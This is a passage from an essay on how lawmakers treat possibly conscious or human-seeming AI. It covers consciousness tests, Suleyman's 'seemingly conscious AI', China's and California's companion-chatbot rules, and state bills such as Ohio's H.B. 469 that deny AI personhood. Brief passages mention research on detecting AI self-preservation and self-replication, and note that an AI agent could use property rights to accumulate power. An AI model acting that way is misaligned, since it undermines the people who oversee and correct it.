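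The policy is more permissive than Metzinger's moratorium in one respect, since it allows a machine that everyone agrees is conscious. In practice it might forbid more, because serious doubt among other people is enough to break the rule, even if the developer neither aimed at consciousness nor knowingly risked it. Engineers might also be unable to progress from clearly unconscious machines to clearly conscious ones without building some whose consciousness is in doubt.

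Regulators would have difficulty deciding which machines have an "unclear" status. Some philosophers already think that today's leading language models might be conscious, while others find the idea absurd. If a few respectable dissenters are enough to make a machine's status unclear, the policy forbids those models now. If most experts must be in doubt, the models may be legal until opinion shifts, and a finished product could then become illegal without any change to its software.

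### Representative Sherman's "creature"

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, wants the government to pay for research into preventing machine minds. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from his office, distinguishes AI as a tool in human hands from AI as a "creature" with its own objectives. The bill deals only with the second kind. It would authorise research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement standards.

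The programme would develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and the formation of a machine's own goals. Researchers can test for self-replication by putting a model on an isolated network and seeing whether it copies itself to another machine, but no comparable experiment would reveal self-awareness.

Sherman's main concern is control, and he compares people facing a more intelligent machine to the Neanderthals facing our ancestors. He developed the bill with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His complaint that industry does virtually nothing about catastrophic risks is hard to reconcile with the companies' own testing, though that testing may be inadequate. But a research programme is a sensible response while nobody can yet identify a self-aware machine, since failing to find a test would cost the government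 only a few million dollars.

### Why consciousness resists a test

To test a machine for consciousness, an official would first have to choose a theory of consciousness. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, cites a survey that lists 22 theories. Some identify consciousness with a kind of information processing, which a computer could carry out. Others tie it to the physical structure of the brain or to being alive. Suleyman repeats the neuroscientist Anil Seth's remark that a simulated storm does not make it rain inside the computer. If Seth is right, even a perfect simulation of a brain might feel nothing.

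Scientists study consciousness in animals mostly through behaviour. Hermit crabs, for example, are less likely to abandon a shell after an electric shock if they prefer that kind of shell. They seem to weigh the shock against the quality of the shell, which is some evidence that the shock feels bad and does not merely trigger a reflex.

The same kind of evidence is much weaker for a language model because the model, unlike a crab, has learned from human writing that includes many descriptions of pain. A model that pleads for its life may be imitating people who did. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem, meaning that a system can meet the behavioural criteria without having the experiences those criteria are meant to detect.

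Asking a machine whether it is conscious does not help much, because its developer has shaped the answer. A company can train one version of a model to deny having feelings and another to describe them. The two versions might have almost identical internal workings, in which case at least one of the answers would be unreliable.

Researchers can sometimes check a model's statements against what is happening inside it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted patterns of activity representing particular concepts into the company's models, then asked the models whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests that some models have a limited and unreliable ability to report on their own states. It is not evidence that they experience those states, since a device such as a thermostat can display its own state without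 experiencing anything.

### Looking for indicators

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues propose assessing AI systems for consciousness by examining their design and how they work, rather than their behaviour or self-reports. They assume that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. They derive 14 indicator properties from several scientific theories of consciousness, each a feature that a computer system could have and that at least one theory links to consciousness. A system with more of these properties is a better candidate for consciousness, but they don't specify how many would be enough.

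Four of the indicators come from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. An assessor looks for several specialised modules that work in parallel, a shared workspace with room for only some of their information, a broadcast of the workspace's contents to all the modules, and a form of attention that lets the system call on different modules in turn during a complex task. Other indicators include feedback within the system, the ability to distinguish reliable perceptions from noise, and a model of the system's own attention.

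In 2023, the team concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Language models of the time had some features resembling a workspace, but information passed through their layers in one direction as they produced each token. An agent that keeps notes, controls software tools and revises its plans has a more complicated design, so the 2023 conclusion about language models does not settle whether such an agent is a strong candidate.

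The method gives inspectors something to look for, and training a model to deny its feelings does not affect most of the indicators. But it depends on the assumption about computation, which Seth and others reject. A ban based on the list would also give developers a reason to remove individual indicators. A company might widen the workspace slightly so that information no longer had to compete to enter it, then claim that its machine was legal. This would prevent suffering if the theory was right, but otherwise it would only change the machine's score.

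### One robot under two theories

Suppose a company builds a care robot with separate programs for vision, speech, memory and planning. The programs compete to put information into a small shared store, and the information that gets in is sent to all the other programs. When the robot sees a resident fall, information about the fall displaces everything else in the store, and every program responds to it. On a straightforward reading of global workspace theory, the robot is conscious of the fall.

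Integrated information theory, by contrast, equates consciousness with how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a single whole, a quantity written as Φ (phi). Software matters only through its effect on what the hardware physically does. Supporters of the theory think the robot feels nothing, because the way an ordinary computer chip's components are connected gives it almost no Φ. If engineers ran the same programs on a chip with dense physical feedback, the robot might be conscious according to the theory, although it would behave exactly as before.

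The two theories can also disagree in the opposite direction. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, simple grid of logic gates would have a very high Φ without doing anything intelligent. He meant this as an objection, but Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, accepted that the grid would be conscious. Under global workspace theory it would not be, because it has no specialised modules and broadcasts nothing. If Tononi is right, the grid is a real design for the fourth test machine, which is conscious but not very capable.

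A regulator could respond to this disagreement by estimating probabilities. Imagine two panels of experts assessing the care robot on its ordinary chip. Both accept that it counts as conscious under global workspace theory but not under integrated information theory, or under theories that require a living body. They differ only in how much they trust each theory:

| Theory | Is the robot conscious? | Panel A's confidence | Panel B's confidence |
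|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes | 60% | 10% |
| Integrated information | No | 10% | 60% |
| Only living things are conscious | No | 30% | 30% |
| **Chance that the robot is conscious** | | **60%** | **10%** |

If the law banned any machine with at least a 20 per cent chance of being conscious, Panel A would ban the robot and Panel B would allow it. To settle the matter, they would need better evidence about the theories rather than further inspection of the robot, because they already agree about how it works. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a joint test of these two theories, using brain recordings from 256 people. Some results supported each theory, but others challenged central claims of both.

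### Seemingly conscious AI

Suleyman thinks this debate is a distraction for now. He sees no evidence that present language models are conscious, and expects the trouble to come from people who believe they are. In August 2025, he warned that companies could build "seemingly conscious AI" within two or three years, using methods that already existed or soon would. He fears that users will become dependent on these systems, lose touch with reality and demand that AI have rights or even citizenship. He lists eight features that such a system would need:

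- fluent and persuasive language
- an empathetic personality
- a long and accurate memory
- claims to have experiences of its own
- a consistent sense of self
- apparent desires, such as curiosity
- the ability to set goals and plan how to reach them
- the freedom to act without asking permission each time

Suleyman accepts that most of these features are useful. An agent that repairs software needs language, memory, planning and considerable freedom to act. That is half the list, yet few people would mistake the agent for a conscious being, so no single feature works as a threshold for a ban. Suleyman says the illusion comes from combining the features, but he does not specify how many are needed.

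His practical advice is narrower, and he sums up its aim as "personality without personhood". Companies should not claim that their AI is conscious or encourage users to think so. An AI should not say that it feels shame or jealousy, or that it wants to live independently. Developers should add moments that remind users they are not talking to a person, and he suggests that the law might require this.

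Microsoft made its own assistant more personal in October 2025, two months after the essay. It improved Copilot's long-term memory and added Mico, an optional animated character that changes expression and colour during spoken conversations. Neither change contradicts Suleyman's advice, because Mico does not have to claim any feelings. But both strengthen features on his list, and a competitor could use "personality without personhood" to defend almost any companion that avoided the word "conscious".

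Suleyman calls seemingly conscious AI inevitable but also insists that it will appear only if somebody deliberately builds it. He reconciles these claims by pointing out that building it would be easy, since anyone with a laptop and access to a commercial model could give the model a personality and a life story by writing instructions in plain English. A norm among the large companies would therefore not cover all of these users unless the companies also restricted what people could do with their models.

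### China's rules on human-like interaction

China has made human-like AI services a legal category. Five government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to the translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, Article 2 covers services that use AI to imitate a natural person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style and to offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction.

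This resembles *Dune*'s rule against the likeness of a human mind, but it is much narrower because it also requires continuing emotional interaction. A tax program that reasons like an accountant is outside the definition because it does not offer users an emotional relationship. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives AI companions, emotional care and virtual relationships as examples of what the rules cover.

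The word "continuing" was a late addition. The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) covered products and services that interacted emotionally with people through text, pictures, sound or video. That might have included a general chatbot that comforted a student after a failed exam. In February, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that the rules' effect would depend heavily on whether they covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final wording favours the narrower reading, which covers only companions.

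The definition still leaves the boundary vague. A student might use a chatbot for homework all year and talk to it about a family quarrel every few weeks. These emotional conversations continue over time but are a small part of what the service does. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) also think the definition needs work. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they recommend combining a general description with a list of specific services, and separating the duties of companies that provide a service directly from the duties of companies that contribute to it indirectly.

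China regulates anthropomorphic AI interaction services rather than banning them. The official aims include the "healthy development" of the industry as well as national security, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Latham & Watkins list requirements on content, safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for children and elderly people, none of which depends on whether the machine has feelings.

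Companies may nevertheless drop some products rather than work out how to comply. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, would disable human-like custom agents ahead of the rules. By removing the whole feature, a company avoids deciding which characters offer continuing emotional interaction. Users may lose harmless characters along with risky ones, even though the rules would have allowed both under certain conditions.

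### California's companion chatbots

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, defines a similar category by what a chatbot can do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law's text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive and human-like responses, and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to keep up a relationship over several conversations.

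Almost any good general-purpose chatbot can do these things, whatever its maker intended. A lonely customer might even confide in an online shop's assistant every evening. The legislature therefore needed exclusions. An earlier version, described by the California State Assembly, excluded only customer-service bots, but the law as passed excludes three groups:

| Excluded product | Condition |
|---|---|
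| Business and research bots | Used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, internal research or technical help |
| Video-game characters | Discuss only the game, and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sex |
| Voice-controlled speakers | Do not keep up a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses |

Because the first condition uses the word "only", an office assistant that also chats about a user's weekend might not qualify for the exclusion. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition could include website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes.

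But there is a good reason to include general assistants. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had given him information about suicide methods. A law that covered only products sold as companions would not have applied to ChatGPT.

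California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would take it for a human. Users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York had already passed similar transparency and safety rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

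In September 2026, Newsom signed a stricter law for children, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), which OpenAI publicly supported. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from telling a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". This goes beyond the requirement to disclose that a chatbot is artificial, because a machine can seem conscious without seeming human.

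Adam's Law also restricts several of the features on Suleyman's list:

| Suleyman's feature | Restriction for children under Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Persuasive language | No flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Empathetic personality | No simulated romantic interest; no encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Memory | Off by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16 |
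| Claims of experience | No claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Sense of self, desires, planning and freedom to act | No specific limit on these features |

The restrictions mainly limit the features that make a chatbot emotionally engaging and have little effect on its usefulness as an agent. An operator that does not determine users' ages must give everyone the protections for children, so some adults may also get a chatbot that cannot claim to be conscious. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Most of the requirements apply from 1 July 2027.

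The state has been more reluctant to ban chatbots outright. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that in 2025, hours after signing the disclosure law, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept AI chatbots from anyone under 18 unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. But in 2026 he signed SB 867, which Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes as a four-year ban on making or selling toys for children under 16 that include chatbots. An inspector can apply this ban fairly easily by checking whether a toy contains a chatbot and who the toy is for.

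### The case for and against judging by appearance

Officials can enforce a rule on appearance without choosing between theories of consciousness. They can read a chatbot's messages, count how often it claims to have feelings and ask ordinary users what they think it is. The harm they want to prevent also doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious, since a teenager can become isolated through talking to it either way. IBM published a similar argument from Francesca Rossi, its head of AI ethics, who doubts that people will become wiser or thrive if they come to perceive AI as conscious.

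However, a notice that a chatbot is artificial may not change how people respond to it. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Restrictions on chatbots' memory, flattery and simulated romance could have more effect, because they change the conversation itself.

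These rules can also restrict harmless products. If a nine-year-old asks a chatbot to play a dragon who has lost his egg, the dragon might say that he is sad. The child probably understands that this is a story, but a cautious company might block the sentence because the chatbot appears to claim an emotion. A language tutor with a cheerful personality could raise similar doubts. But a robot puppy that whimpered when its owner reached for the off switch could seem sentient without meeting the Chinese or Californian definition, because it does not imitate a person or use language.

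The more serious objection is that a rule on appearance could hide a real mind. Suleyman wants AI to say that it has no consciousness. If a company trained a conscious machine to say this, the machine would deny its own suffering, and users would have less reason to suspect it. Adam's Law does not require a denial, so a chatbot could tell a child only that it is an AI. Some American states have gone further and declared by statute that AI is not sentient.

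Supporters of these rules can reply that little is lost, because a model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence. That is true of today's chatbots, but such statements may become better evidence if researchers get better at checking them against a model's internal activity. A reasonable compromise would restrict what a commercial product tells its users while letting independent researchers study versions without this training. Adam's Law allows this, since it applies to chatbots available to users and the relevant clause concerns what they tell children.

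Schwitzgebel and Garza want developers to design machines so that users' emotional reactions match the machines' real moral status. A machine's design should not lead people to grieve for a program that feels nothing, or to mistake a machine that can suffer for an ordinary appliance. Suleyman's advice follows the first half of this principle. Applying the second half requires knowing which machines can suffer, so rules about appearance cannot replace research on consciousness indefinitely.

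### Both kinds of rule on the four test machines

The table applies the bans on being conscious and the rules on seeming conscious to the four test machines.

| Test machine | Metzinger's moratorium | Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy | Suleyman's advice | China's rules | California's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
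| Chess engine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Leading language-model agent | Research banned if its makers know they are risking consciousness | Banned if expert disagreement makes its status unclear | Allowed if it does not present itself as conscious | Covered if it offers continuing emotional interaction in a human style | Covered if it can meet social needs, unless its use is excluded |
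| Conscious but weak machine | Research banned if its makers aimed at consciousness or knowingly risked it | Banned while its status is unclear | Allowed if it seems unconscious | Not covered unless it acts as a human-like companion | Not covered unless it can hold a conversation and meet social needs |

The chess engine would be harder to classify if its maker added a character that played as the opponent and chatted with the player. California's exclusion for video games would apply as long as the character discussed only chess. If the character asked how the player was feeling and remembered the answer the following week, it might count as a companion, even though the same engine would still be choosing the moves.

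The language-model agent could be legal under one kind of rule and illegal under the other. A company could satisfy Suleyman by giving it a flat style and deleting every reference to feelings. This would not help under Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy, because the experts who suspect the agent is conscious mostly base their suspicion on how it works.

Metzinger had conscious but weak machines in mind when he proposed his moratorium, since he warns that a system of low intelligence might suffer intensely. But if Tononi's grid of logic gates is conscious, an engineer could build one for some routine purpose without suspecting that it was, and the moratorium would not apply. The rules on appearance would not apply either, because the grid would look like an ordinary circuit board. A calculator programmed to display "Please don't turn me off" would go against Suleyman's advice.

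## State laws that deny AI personhood

Rules on conscious and human-seeming machines limit what companies may build or sell. Several American states instead allow companies to build a machine mind but deny it legal personhood. The most detailed measure of this kind, Ohio's House Bill 469, is still only a proposal. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican chair of the Ohio House's technology committee, introduced it on 23 September 2025.

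### Ohio's bill, clause by clause

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, that works by data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic or "other computational methods". This is much wider than the European Union's definition, which excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Ohio's definition covers language-model agents and chess engines, and probably pocket calculators, which solve arithmetic problems using rules-based logic. It may miss machines that are conscious but have few abilities, such as Tononi's grid of logic gates. One theory counts the grid as conscious, but it simulates no human mental ability, so the bill would not declare it nonsentient.

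The bill declares every system that meets the definition nonsentient "for all purposes under the laws of this state". Nobody may grant such a system any form of legal personhood, or consider it to have consciousness, self-awareness or "similar traits of living beings". The bill doesn't define these traits, and hardly needs to, because it denies them to all AI systems without requiring that any be examined.

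Under the bill, an AI system also cannot marry a human or another AI system, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Any such marriage or appointment is void, meaning it has no legal effect, so the bill needs no fine or prison term for someone who holds a wedding with a chatbot. The ban on holding company office is easier to get around, because a human director could sign whatever the software recommends.

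The property clause stops the law from recognising an AI system as an entity that can own or control property. In *Married to the Wrong Idea*, the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, warns that this could void smart contracts, programs that hold digital money and release it when set conditions are met. The warning is probably overstated, because the clause does not forbid a program to move money and, unlike the clauses on marriage and company office, does not make anything void.

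The next sentence is more troublesome because it attributes all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating the system. Read literally, this would give an automated investment service ownership of its customers' savings. A judge would surely resist that reading, but the drafters could rule it out by limiting the sentence to assets that nobody else owns.

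Under the bill, an AI system can never be liable for the harm it causes. The owner or user who "directed or employed" it is responsible, even if the harm results from misuse. Developers are liable only for defects or negligence. But the bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, so a developer is also an owner and could be liable for misuse that the developer rule excuses. The bill does not define "user". Someone who follows a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is its user, so the company could argue that he is responsible for his own injury.

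Owners must supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and they or the developers must report serious incidents. They cannot escape liability merely by labelling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained". In the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, Strohacker (2025) notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" (behaviours that nobody programmed) but then never uses the term. The drafters may have meant to rule out the argument that a machine's unexpected abilities could earn it a new status.

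### The sponsor's reasons and the hearings

Claggett's main reason is religious. *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) reports his view that humans are made in the image of God (*imago dei*) and that no synthetic intelligence can be, however well developed. He says that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. He wants the law to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient".

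Claggett's donkey example supports only the half of his bill that denies machines personhood. Donkeys are sentient but are not legal persons. If legal personhood depends on being human, a machine could also be sentient without being a person, so the bill could deny machines personhood without declaring anything about what they feel.

He also has two reasons that do not depend on his faith. He wants courts to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". And according to Fox News, he is less worried about robot weddings than about AI acquiring a spouse's powers, such as making medical and financial decisions. The bar on personhood would do more to prevent this than the ban on marriage, which would achieve little because people can already give power of attorney to a friend.

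The committee held three hearings in October and November 2025. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists six witnesses, including Claggett, with three for the bill, one against and two who took neither side. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the supporters, said the bill would stop a corporation that deployed an AI system from blaming its "AI agent" for the damage. He later called for something more measured than Sanders and Casar's ban.

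The opponent was TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI companies. It argued that the definition could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software", that the liability rules were "an existential risk" for developers, and that product liability law already covered defective design. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, agreed that the definition was too broad, pointing out that it would include spellcheckers and GPS navigation. But he said that product liability law generally does not apply to software, because software is not tangible property. If he is right, the bill would fill a gap in the law, though at a considerable cost to software companies. He asked for an exemption for open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use.

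Scott also wanted the bill to use the word "consciousness" instead of "sentience", because animals are sentient but nobody would let them make important decisions. By consciousness he meant not only having experiences but also autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. His wording fits the ban on holding company office better. But a machine might make good decisions without experiencing anything, so a lack of consciousness is a weak reason to keep it off a board.

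Claggett promised amendments, particularly to the definition of AI. By August 2026, the committee's *Technology and Innovation* page listed no fourth hearing. In November he said that none of the eight AI bills before his committee, including the ban on AI marriage, was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. He thought they all threatened people's liberty or imposed unnecessary burdens. If lawmakers do not pass the bill by mid-December, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next legislature.

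### The states that have passed laws

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and it was not mainly about AI. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes how the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned a committee about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. She said that groups were using personhood to stop people from exploiting natural resources. The law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". Her first draft had "animals" without "nonhuman", which could have been read as denying personhood to humans.

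Utah's H.B. 249 (2024) forbids any governmental entity from granting or recognising legal personhood for a list of things that includes land, bodies of water, plants, animals and AI. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), the list has eleven categories, and bills in other states have copied it word for word. One of these bills, in Washington State, followed a vote in Everett to give the Snohomish River legal rights. The bill's sponsor was responding to what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill lists AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather.

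Missouri's H.B. 1462, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, is much closer to Ohio's bill. It covers only AI, declares it non-sentient, and bars it from marrying, owning property or holding company office. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* (2026) has the same title and similar terms. Mike Moon sponsored a version in the state Senate after trying an AI companion that, he said, never told him he was wrong. At a hearing in March, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that unclear definitions would invite lawsuits and deter investment, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

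AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and laws in four of them, as of September 2026. The table lists those four laws and the Ohio and Missouri bills.

| State | What the text does | What it covers besides AI | Declares AI nonsentient? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood | Environmental elements, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects | No | Law since 2022 |
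| North Dakota | Defines "person" | General definition | No | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids granting or recognising personhood | Ten other categories, including land, water and plants | No | Law since 2024 |
| Tennessee | Defines "person" | Algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine | No | Law since April 2026 |
| Missouri | Forbids personhood, marriage, property and company office | Nothing | Yes | Not law by September 2026 |
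| Ohio | The same, with detailed rules on liability | Nothing | Yes | In committee in November 2026 |

AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood, but Liebman counts only Idaho's and Utah's. North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes. Tennessee's law, as FastDemocracy summarises it, is also a definition. The distinction could matter in court, because a judge might accept that "person" excludes AI in statutes and still recognise some right for an AI system under judge-made law. Idaho's and Utah's wording gives judges much less room to do that.

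Tennessee's definition excludes "any type of machine", which would include the mangle that the Erewhonians argued about. Such an over-inclusive definition does almost no harm in a law that only denies personhood, because nobody was going to treat a mangle as a person. Ohio's wide definition causes trouble because the bill also uses it to set rules on property, supervision and liability.

More states may pass such laws. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, though it was not among the four state laws as of September. Most sponsors have been Republicans, but Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is proposing a similar law in Kentucky (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

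### Fiction, presumption or fact

A legislature that declares AI nonsentient may be creating a *legal fiction*, which treats something as true for legal purposes whether or not anyone believes it. Erewhon's law treated illegal inventors as having typhus, though the Erewhonians knew they did not. In real law, an adopted child counts as the adoptive parents' own for purposes such as inheritance. A DNA test would not change this, because adoption is not a claim about blood relationship.

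The declaration could also be a *rebuttable presumption*, which stands until somebody disproves it. Many legal systems presume that a person missing for seven years is dead, but evidence that she is alive rebuts this. Or the declaration could be a *claim of fact*, which is true or false whatever the legislature decides, just as a polluted river would still make people ill if a statute declared it clean.

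Ohio's bill gives nobody a way to present evidence that a particular machine is sentient, so its declaration that AI systems are not sentient is not a rebuttable presumption. The wording resembles a legal fiction, since it applies "under the laws of this state" and controls only what people may consider an AI system to be. Yet Claggett clearly believes that AI systems are not sentient, and presumably so would most legislators who voted for the bill.

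Ohio's declaration is probably best understood as a conclusive presumption, a rule that may well be true but that no evidence can overturn. Under the old common law, for example, a child under seven could not commit a crime, even if a prosecutor could prove that a particular six-year-old had acted with criminal intent. The rule was accurate for nearly all young children, and it spared the courts an inquiry into each one. Ohio's declaration would work the same way, but with less evidence behind it, because scientists know far more about six-year-olds than about machine consciousness.

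The declaration also adds little to the bill. Without it, the bill would still bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, running companies or bearing liability. The declaration would matter mainly if another law protected sentient beings in general, for instance from cruelty, because it would stop a court from applying that law to a machine.

Such a law might have more influence outside the courts. A cautious public university, for example, might hesitate to study a possibility that its state had officially ruled out. The Regulatory Review compares the effect to that of the Dickey Amendment of 1996, in which Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 per cent. The comparison is weak, because the amendment threatened an agency's budget and the state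 bills contain nothing about research money.

### Corporations are persons without consciousness

A legal person does not have to be conscious. Supporters of these bills often assume otherwise when they argue that AI cannot be a person because it is not conscious. A corporation owns property, signs contracts and pays fines, but it feels nothing. Liebman notes that American law also treats ships and municipalities as persons. Consciousness is also not enough to make something a legal person. American courts have refused to recognise elephants and chimpanzees as persons, mostly by appealing to history, dictionaries and what lawmakers intended, without having to deny that the animals have feelings.

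Utah's law does not take personhood away from corporations, although its sponsor, Walt Brooks, said that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it". North Dakota's original bill was more consistent, since it would have denied personhood to corporations and governmental entities as well as AI. Taken literally, it could have left companies unable to own their offices, and the legislature dropped it.

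The sponsors' real criterion seems to be membership in the human species. The law review essay *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, also have laws that treat embryos as people, though an early embryo is not conscious either. A legislature can coherently reserve personhood for humans and make an exception for useful institutions, but then it does not need to decide whether machines are sentient.

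Legal scholars mostly define personhood without mentioning consciousness. Under the orthodox theory, which Liebman traces to John Chipman Gray's work of 1909, a person is anything that has legal rights or duties. The legal scholar Visa Kurki instead describes personhood as a bundle of separate powers and protections, such as being able to sue, own property or be held liable. A person need not have the whole bundle; a baby, for example, cannot be sued for negligence.

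Kurki's theory suggests that a legislature could grant or refuse each power separately instead of enacting a complete ban. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help the law hold them accountable. An agent with its own goals would need money and computing power to pursue them, so a court could punish it by taking these away, whether or not it felt anything. Nobody has tested whether this would work. A legislature could still withhold particular rights because of their risks. An agent could use property rights to accumulate power, and if AI systems could vote, a company could copy one a million times before an election.

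A defender of the bans can reply that a corporation is made up of people. Its managers fear prison and its shareholders fear losing money, so legal penalties influence them. This difference between a corporation and a machine is a much better argument against AI personhood than the machine's lack of consciousness.

### Keeping owners responsible

Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, thinks AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he gives the example of a company that blames the software in its self-driving car for a crash.

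No American court treats AI as a legal person, so a company cannot yet pass its debts to an AI system. Even if AI systems were legal persons, the law would not have to excuse their owners. An employer normally pays for harm that an employee causes at work, even though the employee is a legal person. A legislature could make owners liable in the same way without deciding what an AI system is.

Denying AI personhood is still a sensible precaution against companies setting up an AI "person" with almost no money to take on their legal liability, as some already do with subsidiaries. Ohio's bill would prevent this for AI. The bill is less strict about subsidiaries, since a parent company would be liable for a subsidiary's violations only in certain cases, such as when it had deliberately left the subsidiary without enough money to pay.

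The bill works badly when nobody can find an owner. Suppose an anonymous programmer releases an agent that earns digital currency and later defrauds a pensioner. The agent controls enough money to repay her, but under the bill it cannot own the money, and any attempt to hold it liable is void. She would have to find the programmer. A court might be able to seize the money as unclaimed property, but the bill provides no procedure for this.

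### If the evidence changes

Courts also need certainty, and a judge hearing a divorce or a claim over a car crash should not have to choose between theories of consciousness. Claggett wants "no question regarding the legal status of AI". A ban on personhood is enough to provide this certainty. Declaring machines nonsentient as well does not add to it, because the judge would reach the same verdict without the declaration.

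The Regulatory Review objects that these laws provide no way to reconsider AI personhood in light of later evidence. None has a sunset clause, which would make the law expire unless legislators renewed it, or requires a scientific review. The article cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within ten years, though it does not claim that today's systems are conscious. It suggests a ten-year sunset, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies reports a major change in the science. Britain already has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience.

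Legislators can reply that the article exaggerates when it claims the laws close the question permanently, because they can repeal any statute whenever they like. But repeal needs a sponsor and a majority, and machines have no votes to offer in return for support. A review clause would be a small burden and would not weaken the ban in the meantime.

For now, the laws mainly restrict judges, who might otherwise extend personhood one case at a time. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that the legislature took over a decision that belongs to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026. Utah can respond that judges who rejected animal personhood in other states repeatedly said such decisions were for legislatures.

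## Autonomous weapons and the search for a definition

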